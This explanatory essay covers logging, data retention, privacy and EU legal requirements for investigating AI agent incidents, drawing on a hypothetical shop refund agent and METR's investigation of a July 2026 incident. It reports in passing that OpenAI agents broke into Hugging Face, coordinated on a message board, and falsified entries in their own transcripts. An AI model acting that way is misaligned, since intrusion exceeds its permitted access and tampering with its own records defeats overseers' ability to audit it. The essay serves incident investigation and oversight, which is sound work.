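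These figures cover only text. Copies of an agent's files and databases can be much larger, and for a coding agent they may account for most of the cost. Images and other attachments also take more space, but the shop needs to store each one only once.

### The records from July 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had far more complete records than most businesses would. METR describes them in enough detail to show which gaps in them cause trouble.

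The outside investigators worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which often ran to many millions of tokens each. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, they would all fit in about 26 GB, which is very little storage for a company of that size.

On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196, which it found with a simple search for any agent that used the message board. METR substantially expanded and revised its report as the data improved. Transcripts chosen for signs of an attack contain little about agents that saw the same messages and did not join in, so investigators need to know how the transcripts were chosen as well as what they contain.

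The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it did not have the time or computing power to reconstruct these. The investigators devised their own method, which METR describes as reasonably well validated, but the times remain approximate. This matters for a rerun because what an agent reads on a shared board depends on when it looks. Agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, roughly ten a minute, so a five-minute error could put about 50 of them on the wrong side of an agent's decision. The agent's own transcript should include what it read, but a rerun that continued from the decision would also need the board as it stood then.

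To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. But most transcripts were missing small parts, partly because the agents' containers (the isolated environments they worked in) reset, and an unknown number seemed to stop early. Allowing for these gaps, METR estimates that the transcripts covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Other companies could run a similar test, as the shop could by taking 100 refunds from its payment system and checking that its logs contain the model call behind each one.

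A complete record can still be hard to interpret. For their first two visits, the investigators thought a word in many messages referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects. On the third, they learned that it was part of an agent's name. They also found that many agents' runs had ended early on 12 July and could not say why. A log should therefore record whether a run stopped because the agent finished, ran out of budget or lost its container, or because a person shut it down.

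The agents also falsified some entries in their own transcripts, so a company should write its records using software and storage that its agents cannot reach.

Reading the records cost more than keeping them. METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, mostly to have agents running GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts. It reports that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. METR's account of the agents' motives therefore warrants more caution than its counts of transcripts and messages.

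### Who may read the records

The records needed for a rerun contain whatever customers typed. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls kept its engineers from accessing conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic asks users to send in bad conversations with the "/bug" command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button in its apps, and does not propose relaxing those controls. It says it will build tools to investigate such reports without sacrificing privacy, and that users' examples and descriptions of specific changes helped it isolate the three faults.

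Users report a failure only when they notice it and mind it. The customer who was refunded 480 dollars against the shop's policy has no reason to complain. The shop would probably discover the refund in its accounts, perhaps weeks later, and would need a log that had been kept even though nobody reported a problem.

By the time someone investigates an incident, the provider may have deleted its copy of the request. According to Ezell and colleagues, who checked the terms in May 2025, Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Under the default, a request that Anthropic misrouted on 5 August 2025 would have expired on 4 September, the day the company deployed its fix and 13 days before it published an explanation. A customer who then wanted to examine the failed request would have needed their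 own log.

Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers *zero data retention*, under which the provider stores no conversations unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. For ordinary customers, they recommend a default storage period that the company can extend when an investigation begins. They also recommend longer storage for agents that handle risky tasks, such as making purchases or financial decisions, and the refund agent would probably qualify.

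Even under zero retention, if the contract allows it, a provider could keep the model snapshot, server build, sampling settings, harness version and times after deleting the conversation, because these contain no customer text. It could also keep a hash of each request. If the customer later supplied a copy of the request, the provider could use the hash to check whether it was identical to the original. It could then confirm which system had answered and rerun the request with the customer's consent.

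A company that keeps the text can encrypt each session with a separate key, give the keys to someone outside the engineering team, and unlock a session only to investigate an incident. Destroying the key makes the session unreadable, which is one way to honour a deletion request. Holding the keys separately protects customers from staff casually reading their sessions, but the company could still decide to unlock everything, so a key-holder outside the company is safer than a colleague.

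Redacted logs are less useful for reruns because replacing a name can change what a model does. Ezell and colleagues recommend including redacted logs in incident reports, which is sensible for documents that many people will read, but the company should also keep the unredacted request under seal.

Outsiders can examine sensitive records without taking them away. Ezell and colleagues recommend secure access programmes for serious incidents, either on the company's premises or through a special interface to the model. METR's investigation used on-site access, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. OpenAI also limited that report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100, so METR paraphrased the rest. METR says that, apart from the exceptions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's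 conclusions.

METR also says in a footnote to its report that its judgement calls during drafting and redaction were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It stands by its conclusions. Still, readers who cannot see the transcripts have to rely on METR's word, and METR had a reason to be accommodating. An agreement made before any incident on who may read and publish what would reduce that pressure.

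### What the law and standards require

The EU's AI Act has the most relevant legal rules, but it requires logging only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A shop's refund agent probably doesn't count as high-risk.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, the logs are meant to help detect risks and significant modifications, let the provider monitor the system after release, and let the organisation using it oversee its operation. The article does not specify what counts as an event. For an agent, log entries such as "searched the policy page" and "issued a refund" might meet the requirement, but neither would allow a rerun.

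The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must at least include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An investigator could repeat a search with that input and database, but would still not know which version of the model produced the match.

Articles 19 and 26, as adopted in 2024, require providers and deployers respectively to keep any of these logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is much longer than the 30-day default that Ezell and colleagues found, so a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model cannot count on the model provider's copy and has to keep its own.

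Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them, and then to investigate. During the investigation, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. Rebuilding the run on a separate copy and correcting the policy page there does not alter the deployed system, but experimenting with the live system prompt probably does. Even when a provider has to make an urgent repair, it should first save a complete copy of the faulty version so that investigators can still test the cause.

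Most of these duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Technical standards will supply some of the detail that the Act leaves out, mainly ISO/IEC 24970, on logging for AI systems. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June 2026 that it had reached the final draft stage and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a 2026 edition, which suggests that publication was expected that year. Once the EU cites a standard of this kind in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding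 requirements of the Act.

Under ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2025), on which national bodies began voting in November 2025, an organisation logs the events that matter for managing risk and explains its criteria for choosing them in the technical documentation. Timestamps should be accurate enough for the type of event, and connections between entries should be traceable where the risk warrants it.

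This approach suits dangers that someone has foreseen. Before the incident, the shop would probably have listed "agent issues a refund" as a relevant event, but not "harness leaves a sentence out of its summary". According to the draft's own introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. If the shop saves each request, it doesn't have to guess in advance which part of the context will matter.

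VDE's summary of the log contents called for in the draft standard mentions error codes and messages, failed operations and retries, timestamps, and identifiers for components and, where privacy permits, users. It does not mention the model's full input or sampling settings, and according to the summary, the standard imposes no fixed format. The refund produced no error, since the search worked and the payment went through. A log built around errors could therefore be complete by that standard without any trace of the cause.

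So none of these rules requires enough for a faithful rerun, although a company could record everything in the first table above and comply with all of them. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models may come closest to explicitly demanding reconstruction. Ezell and colleagues quote its request for the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable", and for an analysis of the root cause. Under that wording, companies have to explain only what their records allow, so a company that saved little could comply with a short account.
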